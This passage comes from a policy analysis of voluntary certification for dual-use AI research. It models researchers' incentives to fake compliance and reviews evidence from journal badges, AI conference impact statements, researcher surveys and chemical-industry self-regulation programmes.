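Honesty pays better when *v* − *c* is greater than *v* − *f* − *p*(*v* + *L*). The value *v* on its own cancels out, and rearranging gives:

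*p* > (*c* − *f*) / (*v* + *L*) = 9/32, or about 28 percent

Faking saves 9 weeks of work but puts 32 weeks at risk. The careful laboratory would save only 2 weeks by faking, so a detection rate just above 6 percent is enough to deter it.

The laboratory with the most dangerous result is harder to deter. If it would lose 30 weeks by complying, it will not comply for a certificate worth 12 weeks, so it chooses between faking compliance and not applying. Faking is the better choice as long as 11 − 32*p* is above zero, so the certifier must catch more than 34 percent of fakers to keep this laboratory out. The less valuable certificate, worth 6 weeks, gives the careless laboratory no reason to comply, but that laboratory will still fake compliance unless the detection rate is above 5/26, or about 19 percent.

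A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. A certifier that catches 10 percent of fakers would need a penalty of 78 weeks to deter the careless laboratory. If it could only withdraw the certificate, it would have to catch 75 percent. Private certifiers cannot normally fine anyone, so the penalty depends on how employers and funders react. Cihon and colleagues recommend that failing should have significant consequences, but note that a programme may have to publicise its value before other people know to penalise those who fail. To improve accuracy, they recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents.

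The calculation assumes that the certifier never accuses an honest laboratory. If it wrongly accused 5 percent of honest laboratories, the careless laboratory would gain only 0.4 weeks on average from complying honestly, instead of 2, and the certifier would have to catch at least 33 percent of fakers. If the rate of false accusations rose above about 6 percent, the careless laboratory would no longer benefit from complying honestly. A stricter audit that produced more false alarms could therefore drive away the laboratories that the scheme was meant to change.

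Several other simplifications matter. Researchers respond to the detection rate they expect, and the structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein greatly overestimated the risk that a rival would beat them. If fakers overestimated the audit rate in the same way, fewer audits would be needed to deter them, until they learned the true rate. Being caught after five years may hurt a senior scientist less than being caught now. Laboratories can also comply in part, and some are honest even when cheating would benefit them. A team does not know how burdensome compliance will be until it has read the advice, so it may apply in good faith and be tempted to cheat only later.

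### Why a certifier might set a low bar

An accurate, honest certifier can still earn more by setting a low standard. Suppose four laboratories differ in how careful they are, and outsiders who knew how careful each one was would give them credit worth 0, 4, 8 and 12 weeks of work. One certifier charges every customer the same fee, and outsiders know its rules. They give each certified laboratory the average credit of all laboratories with the same seal or grade, and each uncertified laboratory the average credit of all uncertified laboratories. The table shows the most the certifier can earn from each of three policies.

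| What the certifier issues | Laboratories that buy | Highest fee (weeks) | Total income (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seal with a low bar | Those worth 4, 8 and 12 | 8 | 24 |
| One seal with a high bar | The one worth 12 | 8 | 8 |
| An exact grade for each | Those worth 4, 8 and 12 | 4 | 12 |

With the low bar, the three laboratories holding the seal each receive the average credit of 8 and the one without it receives nothing, so each holder would pay up to 8. With exact grades, the certifier can charge at most 4 without losing its least careful customer. The low bar earns the certifier twice as much as the grades and three times as much as the high bar, without deceiving anyone. But the laboratory worth 12 receives no more credit than the one worth 4, so it has no reason to keep up its higher standard.

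A certifier could charge more for higher grades, or have a foundation pay its costs so that its income did not depend on how many seals it issued. Cihon and colleagues saw a similar conflict of interest in a Danish labelling programme for data security and ethics, then in development, because a single organisation funded by certification fees would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits.

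A certifier has a reason besides money to be lenient, since a new seal needs enough holders for employers to recognise it. Cihon and colleagues point out that an onerous assessment can deter even applicants who meet the criteria. A certifier might start with a low bar and plan to raise it, but by then its members would have an interest in keeping it low.

A single pass mark also loses information that several grades would preserve. Spence showed that a signal can fail because its levels are too far apart. If his workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit would be easy enough for less able workers to get too, and three would not be worthwhile for abler workers. Similarly, a single certificate that most teams could earn would do little to distinguish a team that gave up a major result, while one that required such a sacrifice would exclude almost every other team.

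Certificates could be graded by what the advice required, such as no change, a delay, or withholding part of the work. The certifier would then need to make finer judgements and would face more disputes over them. The highest grade might also have to be kept in a confidential record, as with work withheld entirely, to avoid drawing attention to the most dangerous results.

### Rewards and sanctions in a race

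The laboratories in these examples decide alone, but a delay is more damaging when a rival is close behind. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a mathematical model of competition between AI developers, and later papers used it to compare incentives. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), pairs of teams race towards a large prize over many rounds. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Teams tend to imitate others that have done better, so successful behaviour spreads.

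When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, only *s* and *r* matter. Two unsafe teams share the prize just as two safe teams do, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their gains with probability 1 − *r*. So the teams do better all being safe than all being unsafe when *s*(1 − *r*) < 1, which is equivalent to *r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Imitation favours safety only at a higher level of risk, because an unsafe team always beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Two teams of the same kind win half each. Across both kinds of opponent, an unsafe team therefore wins three times as much in total as a safe one, and it wins *s* times as fast. Safe conduct has the advantage only when 3*s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

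If unsafe teams work one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the danger is so great that safe conduct spreads without help. Below 33 percent, taking risks benefits the teams as a whole. Incentives are useful between the two thresholds, where all the teams would gain if everyone took precautions, but teams stop taking them because they imitate the winners.

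These thresholds count only losses to the teams themselves. In dual-use research, most of the harm would fall on other people, so work that is low-risk in the model could still be bad for the public.

Han and colleagues then added teams that reward safe rivals by helping them work faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Helping slows the giver down, so rewards make safe conduct more competitive only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, the upper threshold falls from 78 to 44 percent. Few teams end up giving rewards, because safe teams that accept help without offering any do better. The rewards from a certificate would come from funders and employers, who are outside the race and so would not fall behind in it by giving them.

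In other versions, safe teams make some sacrifice to slow down unsafe rivals. Between the two thresholds, such sanctions reduced unsafe work at least as well as rewards, except when rewards required a large sacrifice but were highly effective. Where risk was low, powerful sanctions that required little sacrifice also suppressed fast work that benefited the teams, whereas rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better when the risk is clearly high. This favours a certificate for much ordinary AI research, but suggests that it is a weak tool for the few projects that experts already consider very dangerous.

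Rewards do not speed up unsafe work in this model, because only safe teams receive them, though unsafe work remains common where risk is low. But teams in the model can see what their rivals did in the previous round. A certifier that could not detect faked compliance would send grants and staff to reckless teams too, which would speed up their work.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an arrangement closer to a certificate. Before a race, two teams can agree to take precautions. Teams that refuse may take risks without punishment, while those that break a pledge face sanctions from their rival or from an outside institution. Some teams in the model pledge safety and then ignore the pledge. Even so, pledges backed by sanctions improved safety between the two thresholds more than punishment alone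 did, and they did not suppress useful risk-taking elsewhere.

The pledge takes effect only if both teams agree, so unlike an ordinary certificate, it also protects careful teams from rivals that refuse to join. If the rival refuses, most of the teams willing to pledge go ahead without precautions. Cihon and colleagues suggest that certifying research programmes could help rival AI developers trust each other. A certifier could try to build on that by enrolling competing laboratories together, each on condition that the others join.

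Checking such promises costs money, and the models of rewards and pledges largely ignore that cost. *Trust or Check?* (2026) includes it in a model where users learn from experience how far to trust an AI system. It finds that cheaper monitoring is important for encouraging developers to be trustworthy and for helping users judge when to rely on them. Without cheaper monitoring, competitive pressure lets companies shift more and more risk onto users.

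## Whether researchers respond to badges, checklists and impact statements

The weeks of credit in these examples are invented. The closest real evidence concerns the badges that some journals and conferences give to authors who share their data or code. Like the proposed certificate, these badges are voluntary, and someone other than the author awards them. But they reward openness, and researchers usually give up much less by sharing data than by withholding a result.

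### Open data badges in psychology

In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began offering badges for open data, open materials and preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan before collecting the data). To earn the open data badge, researchers had to put all the shareable data behind their accepted paper in an open repository and show the editors that they had done so. The journal then printed the badge at the top of the paper.

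*Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared 838 empirical articles from *Psychological Science*, published between 2012 and May 2015, with 1,640 from four psychology journals that offered no badges. Before *Psychological Science* introduced badges, an average of 2.5 percent of its articles reported open data. Afterwards the average was 22.8 percent, and it reached 39.4 percent in the first half of 2015. In the comparison journals the average fell from 3.3 to 2.1 percent, so *Psychological Science* gained about 21 percentage points relative to them. The share of its articles reporting open materials rose less, from 12.7 to 30.3 percent, while the share in the comparison journals went from 19.3 to 20.6 percent. Kidwell and colleagues gave no confidence intervals because they had counted every article, not a sample.

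A general trend in psychology is unlikely to explain the jump, since it did not occur in the other journals. The badges could still have attracted authors who would have shared their data anyway. Kidwell and colleagues thought this implausible because the journal rejected about 93 percent of submissions, fewer than 3 percent of articles in the field came with open data, and many of the authors published in 2014 had submitted their papers before they could have heard of the badges.

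*Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* reports an objection that is harder to answer, from Hilda Bastian, a critic of the study. She pointed out that the journal introduced four other measures in 2014, so nobody can credit the result to the badges alone. Some of Kidwell's co-authors also worked for the Center for Open Science, which maintains the criteria for the badges. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published its data, which limits the scope for bias but does not separate the effect of the badges from that of the other measures.

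Authors can claim to share data without posting anything useful, so Kidwell's team opened the files. The table covers articles whose authors said the data were on a website or in a repository.

| Articles | Number | Data available | Correct | Usable | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison journals | 37 | 41% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| *Psychological Science* before badges | 10 | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
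| *Psychological Science* after, without a badge | 18 | 78% | 72% | 56% | 39% |
| *Psychological Science* after, with a badge | 46 | 100% | 91% | 76% | 83% |

Articles with badges did best on every measure. Some of the difference may come from who applied, because authors who already kept tidy records needed less work to qualify. The groups are also small. But the criteria probably helped, since they specified exactly what to post and where. About one in six papers with badges still had incomplete data.

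The share of the journal's articles that earned at least one badge rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 83 percent in 2021, according to its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science (APS). *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) found only a moderate increase in transparency across the field between 2017 and 2022. The journal seems to have moved well ahead of its field, but some of that lead may come from authors who favor openness choosing to publish there over those seven years.

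### A randomised trial in medicine

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports an experiment on the open data badge. Authors who submitted papers to *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, could volunteer, and the researchers randomly split 160 papers into two groups of 80. Authors in both groups received an email about data sharing, but only one group's email offered a badge. The journal later rejected 47 papers and two authors withdrew, which left 57 papers in the badge group and 54 in the control group.

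Two papers in each group shared their data openly enough to qualify. The odds ratio was 0.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 9.0), where 1 would mean the badge made no difference.

That interval is too wide to show that badges fail. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues had wanted 171 papers in each group, but recruitment was slow. Slightly under 4 percent of the control group shared their data. If the true odds ratio were 9, the badge would have raised this to about 26 percent, above the 22.8 percent that *Psychological Science* averaged after introducing badges. The trial's results do count against an effect large enough to produce the 39 percent sharing rate of early 2015. The volunteers were also probably more interested in data sharing than most authors, yet hardly any of them shared.

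There are several reasons why the results might differ:

- Medical data often contain confidential information about patients, who may not have consented to publication. For many authors, no badge would have been enough.
- Psychologists had been arguing about reproducibility for years, so more of them already thought they ought to share.
- *Psychological Science* advertised its badges on articles, on its website and in weekly emails. Brian Nosek, one of Kidwell's co-authors, told the trial's authors that badges need this kind of strong signal from the journal. *BMJ Open* authors received a single private email.
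- Control authors in the trial also received encouragement to share. The trial therefore measured what a badge adds to a request, whereas the earlier study measured everything that changed at the journal.

The point about publicity matters most for a certificate because, in Spence's model, a signal is valuable only if an audience recognises it. A badge that an author hears about in one email has almost no audience, and a trial that randomised individual authors could not create that audience. As Rowhani-Farid and colleagues noted, a better test would assign whole journals to offer badges or not, which would be harder and more expensive.

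An earlier study by two of the trial's authors examined *Biostatistics*, a journal that has offered badges for data and code since 2009. It associated the badges with a rise of 7.6 percentage points in data sharing but found no effect on code sharing. After adjusting for time, the estimate for code was a fall of 1.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 7 to a rise of 5.

Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025), in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, searched six databases and found 105 studies of ways to make research more reproducible. Nine of the studies concerned badges, and only six of the 105 were randomised trials. The original researchers judged their intervention a success in 60 cases, but Dudda and colleagues called the evidence "remarkably limited".

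On this evidence, a visible badge can probably persuade a good number of researchers to do something easy that their colleagues already approve of, but there is no sign that it persuades many to do something difficult.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

An open data badge certifies that the data are available, but readers may take it to mean that the results are sound. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) tried to recalculate the results of 25 articles that had earned the badge at *Psychological Science*. According to the review *Incentivising research data sharing*, they succeeded without help for nine articles and with the authors' help for six more. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, mainly because the papers did not describe the analysis clearly.

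The preregistration badge had a worse problem, closer to the one a risk certificate would face. Researchers who preregister promise to run a study in a certain way, much as a team might promise to hold back a model for six months, but they often depart from their plans. APS's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan* describes a study of 23 preregistered papers from *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. In a set of 459 preregistered studies, more than half had dropped or added hypotheses.

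Many of these changes may have been sensible, and some only changed terminology, but a reader who saw the badge would not have known about them. Editors did not check reliably either. In a survey, 34 psychology journal editors said they personally compared papers with their plans about 65 percent of the time, and 35 percent had no formal way of checking.

The journal also gave the badge regardless of how detailed the plan was. *Fixing science means an end to gaming the system* (2024) objects that authors could earn it with a minimal plan, or for a whole paper when they had preregistered only one of several studies. Researchers had responded by meeting the badge's requirements, which fell short of what its designers wanted.

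After awarding 844 badges through 2022, *Psychological Science* withdrew all three types. Authors must now state which parts of a study they preregistered and whether they deviated from the plan, and the journal strongly encourages them to list any deviations in a table. A new badge for computational reproducibility goes only to papers whose results a team of specialist editors can reproduce. APS notes that the editor who introduced the original badges had always meant them as a temporary incentive.

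A certifier could copy the table of deviations by asking teams to record what they did about each recommendation, when, and why they departed from any of the advice. The new editors also scrutinise studies without a preregistration, so that authors do not attract more criticism by revealing their plans. If a conference asked hard questions only of teams with a risk certificate, it would discourage teams from seeking one.

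### Artifact badges in computer science

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges for *artifacts*, meaning the code, data and other digital material behind a computer science paper. Volunteers on an evaluation committee check whether the material is public, whether it works and whether others could reuse it. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) explains that the badges appear on the paper's front page and in ACM's digital library, and that ACM lets each conference interpret the criteria.

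*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers published over a decade at four leading security conferences. Only 40 percent came with artifacts, and introducing evaluation committees produced no statistically significant improvement in whether artifacts were available or worked. Participation is optional, and most conferences evaluate artifacts only after accepting the paper, when its authors already have the publication they wanted.

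In another study, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues found that artifacts from the security conference WiSec, which has a committee, were much like those from two control conferences. At ACSAC, another security conference, participation eventually reached 90 percent of artifacts, but only 40 percent ran. High participation in a badge scheme is therefore weak evidence of better work.

Researchers may also doubt that a badge benefits them. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) cites findings that artifact evaluation generally brought papers no extra visibility, though artifacts from papers with the badge for available artifacts were more likely to stay online in the long term. *Decade-long Utilization Patterns of ICSE Technical Papers and Associated Artifacts* (2024) cites a positive correlation between linking to an artifact and being cited. Neither paper settles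 whether badges help, because teams with more time and money may write better papers and also share more code.

The badges also take a lot of work to run. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) reports that the EuroSys conference needed 98 committee members in 2025, since each usually handles only one to three artifacts. The criteria define each badge but include no instructions for verifying it, so reviewers rely on their own experience. Checking an open data badge is far simpler. It took three minutes on average in the *BMJ Open* trial, because the researchers only had to download a file and see that it opened and contained data. Checking whether a team had followed risk advice would be more like artifact evaluation.

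Artifact badges also compete with the proposed certificate. The badge for available artifacts requires permanent public access, so a team that follows advice to withhold its trained model cannot earn the badge for that model. The *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (2023) says that participants in a panel on reproducing computer systems research feared that reviewers would dismiss papers without all three badges, and that students would avoid work that could not earn them. If that happened in AI, a team that withheld its model out of caution would look less rigorous than one that carelessly released it. A conference could avoid this by letting its committee examine a withheld model in confidence and award a badge based on what it found.

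### Impact statements and checklists at AI conferences

AI conferences have also tried telling authors to think about harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required papers to include a statement of their broader impact. In 2021 it introduced a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact.

Required checklists and impact statements don't reward careful authors. If every author has to write a statement, having one distinguishes nobody, and a careless author can write a paragraph on possible harms as quickly as a careful one. What the statement reveals can still hurt its author. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, includes an incentive to avoid controversial topics among the difficulties with impact statements. An author who describes how criminals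 could use a method gives reviewers a reason to object. Writing vaguely about bias and job losses is safer because it gives reviewers nothing to discuss, but it doesn't help anyone trying to prevent harm.

A checklist reduces this problem slightly. Everyone answers the same questions, so a team doesn't stand out by saying "yes". But a checklist also gives readers less information, because a team that has written only two sentences about negative impacts can truthfully tick the box for having discussed them.

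The Partnership on AI's consultations around this time suggest that authors said little for different reasons. Some thought the consequences of their research were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Expert advice would help the second group even without a certificate, but the first group would need a reward for following it or a rule requiring them to.

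Conferences also have limited control over what authors release. Shevlane notes that researchers often post a paper online when they submit it, and that conferences generally tolerate this. Researchers also upload their code and models for anyone to download. By the time a reviewer reads the impact statement, the dangerous part may have been online for weeks. Shevlane found some minor successes in changing how AI researchers share their work, but slow progress overall and resistance from both researchers and institutions. If a certificate required researchers to get advice before any release, the advice would come early enough, provided that they wanted the certificate.

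### What AI researchers say they would accept

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers directly about publication. They emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. The answers date from September and October 2019, before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 and before chatbots became widespread.

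Most respondents supported sharing research openly, but 59 percent also supported review before publication for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". This is encouraging for a scheme based on expert advice, but only 17 percent of those contacted responded, and people who care about governance may have been more willing to spend 17 minutes answering questions about it. Supporting review in general is also easier than submitting one's own paper and waiting.

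In the survey, 84 percent of respondents said that authors must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22 percent said this about the trained model. Advice to withhold a model would therefore have conflicted with the views of far fewer respondents than advice to withhold the method. A certificate might be enough to persuade researchers to withhold a model but far too little to persuade them to withhold a method. Opinion on sharing models may have changed since 2019, now that so many researchers build on models that others have released.

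Respondents also trusted some organisations more than others to shape AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations above 2 and the Partnership on AI at 1.89. Those who worked in the United States rated the US military at 0.73. A certificate from a scientific association would probably attract more respondents than the same certificate from a defence ministry.

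### Whether rewards weaken researchers' own motives

Some researchers are careful because they think it is right, and a reward could weaken that motive. Economists and psychologists call this *crowding out*. People who did something out of duty start to see it as a service they deserve to be paid for, and they do less of it when the payment stops or does not apply. A researcher who used to worry about every release might come to worry only about those that could earn a certificate.

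Some researchers already seem willing to act on their ethical concerns without a reward. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Fewer would presumably go through with it, but these respondents were contemplating a large personal sacrifice for no reward. A certificate worth a few weeks of work adds little to that motive and might weaken it.

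The badge studies offer only indirect evidence on whether badges crowd out the motive to share. If they did, authors who did not get a badge should have shared less once badges existed. At *Psychological Science* they shared more. Of the 73 articles that reported open data after badges were introduced, 27 had no badge. Those 27 were about 8 percent of all the journal's articles in the period, compared with the 2.5 percent that reported open data before. Some of these authors may have tried for a badge and failed, but the offer evidently did not stop people from sharing without one. Kidwell and colleagues suggested that the mere possibility of a badge may remind authors of values they already hold. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the offer neither helped nor visibly hurt, but with two papers in each group the trial could hardly have detected either effect.

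*Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* raises a narrower and better supported worry, that badges can become a goal in themselves. The thin preregistration plans at *Psychological Science* fit that description. The researchers who wrote them may never have cared much about preregistration, in which case the badge did not crowd out any existing motivation. But it gave vague plans the same credit as detailed ones, and careful researchers who notice this have less reason to keep writing detailed plans. This is another reason for a risk certificate to record what the advice required.

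### The difference in cost

For most authors, sharing data means hours of cleaning files and writing documentation. Critics can use the data to find mistakes, but sharing may also bring citations, and the author keeps the paper. A researcher who withholds a central method may lose the paper and its citations. At *Psychological Science*, a badge and whatever else the journal did were enough to get about two in five authors to do the hours of work that sharing data requires. We can't infer from this whether any of them would have given up weeks of work, let alone a publication.

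The *BMJ Open* results hint that a badge may not be enough when compliance is harder. In both groups, 56 percent of authors said they would provide their data on request, which earned no badge. Many preferred to control who received their data, and the offer of a badge did not change that. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues suggested stronger incentives, such as extra grant money or lower publication fees. The Berlin Institute of Health had already set aside 200,000 euros to divide among scientists who disclosed their original data. A funder that wanted researchers to withhold dangerous results would probably have to offer each of them much more than a share of 200,000 euros.

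A direct test would take teams that experts had advised to change or delay a release, offer certificates to a random half, and compare what the two halves published. Finding enough teams would be difficult. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues wanted 342 papers to detect a rise in data sharing from 8 to 20 percent but recruited fewer than half that number, even though almost any paper with data was eligible. One team of reviewers found dual-use potential in 2.9 percent of biomedical research. If the share were the same among AI projects, a trial that needed 342 projects with dual-use potential would have to screen nearly 12,000.

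## Who seeks certification, and whether it changes them

The third premise is that a certificate changes what researchers do. The selection effect makes this hard to judge, because careful laboratories may be the most willing to apply. Or laboratories that run alarming projects could be the keenest, because they most need a good reputation. The chemical industry provides unusually good evidence on both who joins and whether joining changes them. Many US chemical firms joined a voluntary safety programme, while the government required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions.

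### How a useless certificate can look effective

Suppose 200 laboratories each make the same number of releases. Half are careful and cause 2 incidents per 100 releases, while the other half are careless and cause 10. A certifier admits 100 of them. The table shows the average number of incidents per 100 releases for certified and uncertified laboratories.

| Who joins | What certification does | Certified | Uncertified |
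|---|---|---|---|
| 80 careful, 20 careless | Nothing | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 20 careful, 80 careless | Nothing | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 careful, 80 careless | Halves members' incidents | 4.2 | 3.6 |

In the first row, certified laboratories have fewer than half as many incidents as the others. The certifier could truthfully advertise that figure, although certification prevented no incidents. In the last row, certification prevented half of its members' incidents, yet they still have more than the laboratories that stayed out. Comparing the two groups at a single point in time therefore can't show whether certification works.

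Records from before certification help show whether it changed anything. Suppose the laboratories in the first row all start using better software, and incidents fall by a quarter everywhere. The certified group goes from 3.6 to 2.7 and the uncertified group from 8.4 to 6.3, so the certified group's improvement isn't evidence that certification worked. Economists call this kind of comparison *difference-in-differences*, because they subtract the change in the uncertified group from the change in the certified group. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. If laboratories tend to apply just after hiring a safety officer, the comparison will wrongly attribute the officer's effect to the certificate.

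Analysts can also look for an *instrumental variable*, something that makes some laboratories more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect their safety. If a funder pays the certification fee in one region, for example, analysts can compare laboratories there with laboratories elsewhere. This works only if the regions don't differ in some other relevant way, which is hard to prove. A lottery would be more convincing. A certifier with more applicants than it could assess could draw lots and compare the winners with the losers, since both groups had wanted a certificate.

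### Responsible Care and the firms that joined it

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Nash notes that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public and the government consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. AI may be becoming such an industry. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59 percent of the US public and 55 percent of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

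King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, described how little the programme demanded. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A firm had to reduce its waste, but it chose its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but, when the paper was published in 2000, had never done so for failing to meet the requirements. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules also often limit how far competitors can punish one another.

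King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size making similar products.

In 1990, the 130 member firms in the sample tended to be larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than the non-members. Such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than comparable firms and worked in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox had predicted this, because dirtier firms are more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns, and membership offers some protection. After an accident, for example, a member can argue that it was following accepted practice.

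This differs from Spence's model of education, in which a degree signals ability because less able people find it harder to earn. A careless chemical firm could sign a self-assessment about as easily as a careful one. A research certificate that was easy to get would risk the same problem, and the laboratories most eager to have it might be those whose projects had already attracted criticism.

### Whether membership changed the firms

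Dirty firms usually improve faster than clean ones, because they haven't yet made the easy improvements. After allowing for this, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. In a stricter analysis, which compared each firm with its own past, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That analysis relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

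They also looked at progress before the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. Over the whole period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Without non-members for comparison, the association could easily have taken that fall as proof of success. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

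The programme may still have helped indirectly. King and Lenox suggested that it could have drawn attention to the firms outside it, which then cleaned up. If so, comparing members with non-members would hide part of the benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. The codes covered other matters besides emissions.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion with more data. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables to address self-selection, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. By their estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about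 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the instruments, however, and firms that joined a trade association in the 1980s may have differed from other firms in ways that affected their later pollution.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that the same two economists found significantly fewer accidents among members than non-members between 1988 and 2001. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010, they no longer found an advantage. They suggested that only early members had benefited, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

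The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution because firms have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy their equipment and injure their staff. Much of the harm from pollution falls on strangers. Dual-use research is more like pollution, since its victims are also mostly strangers.

### What outside audits added

Defenders of Responsible Care replied that its critics were describing an outdated programme. In the Duke Chronicle, Yosie said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. He noted that the 2002 World Summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. These points do not contradict the emissions figures, but they raise a fair question about whether emissions would have been different with proper checks.

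Earlier scrutiny had been weak. Li and colleagues recount that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their environmental and safety policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those (about one in ten of all the plants called) answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other firms in the industry, but the reviewers did not carry out a full audit or identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners tried again two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

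From 2005 the association required every member to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. This created a natural test, because other firms did not face the new audits. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both teams checked whether self-selection could explain their results.

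In a 2014 paper, Li and colleagues cited an earlier draft of the emissions study as evidence that members cut pollution more after the audits began, and concluded that audits can help where a programme is failing. The study's published version no longer supports that conclusion.

One likely explanation for the disappointing results is that the auditors certified management systems, so a plant could keep excellent records, hold every required meeting and still emit as much as before. The audits may also have had effects too small for the studies to detect. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have helped bring about the audits, but the two later studies give little reason to think the audits reduced emissions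 or accidents.

### ISO 14001 and other programmes

The international standard ISO 14001 has a better record. Like Responsible Care, it covers how a company manages its effects on the environment and sets no limits on pollution. Independent auditors certify the sites that adopt it. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) chose it as a hard test of whether a voluntary standard can work, because its monitoring and penalties were weak. They studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record and for its decision to join. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities as a group obeyed air-pollution law better than they would have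 without joining.

Other studies of ISO 14001 have found mixed results, and certified sites vary greatly in how they implement it. Li and colleagues mention evidence that it helped early adopters more than later ones. If so, a pilot of a research certificate could also look better than the full scheme, because its first members would be the most committed.

Li and colleagues found the same disagreement in the wider literature. The US Environmental Protection Agency launched a voluntary programme called 33/50 in 1991 to reduce releases of certain toxic chemicals. Several studies concluded that it reduced pollution, while others found that it did not. One of the latter weighted emissions by their danger to health and found no reduction, relative to non-participants, in several key industries. There was also no evidence that members of Sustainable Slopes, a programme for ski resorts, performed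 better than other resorts.

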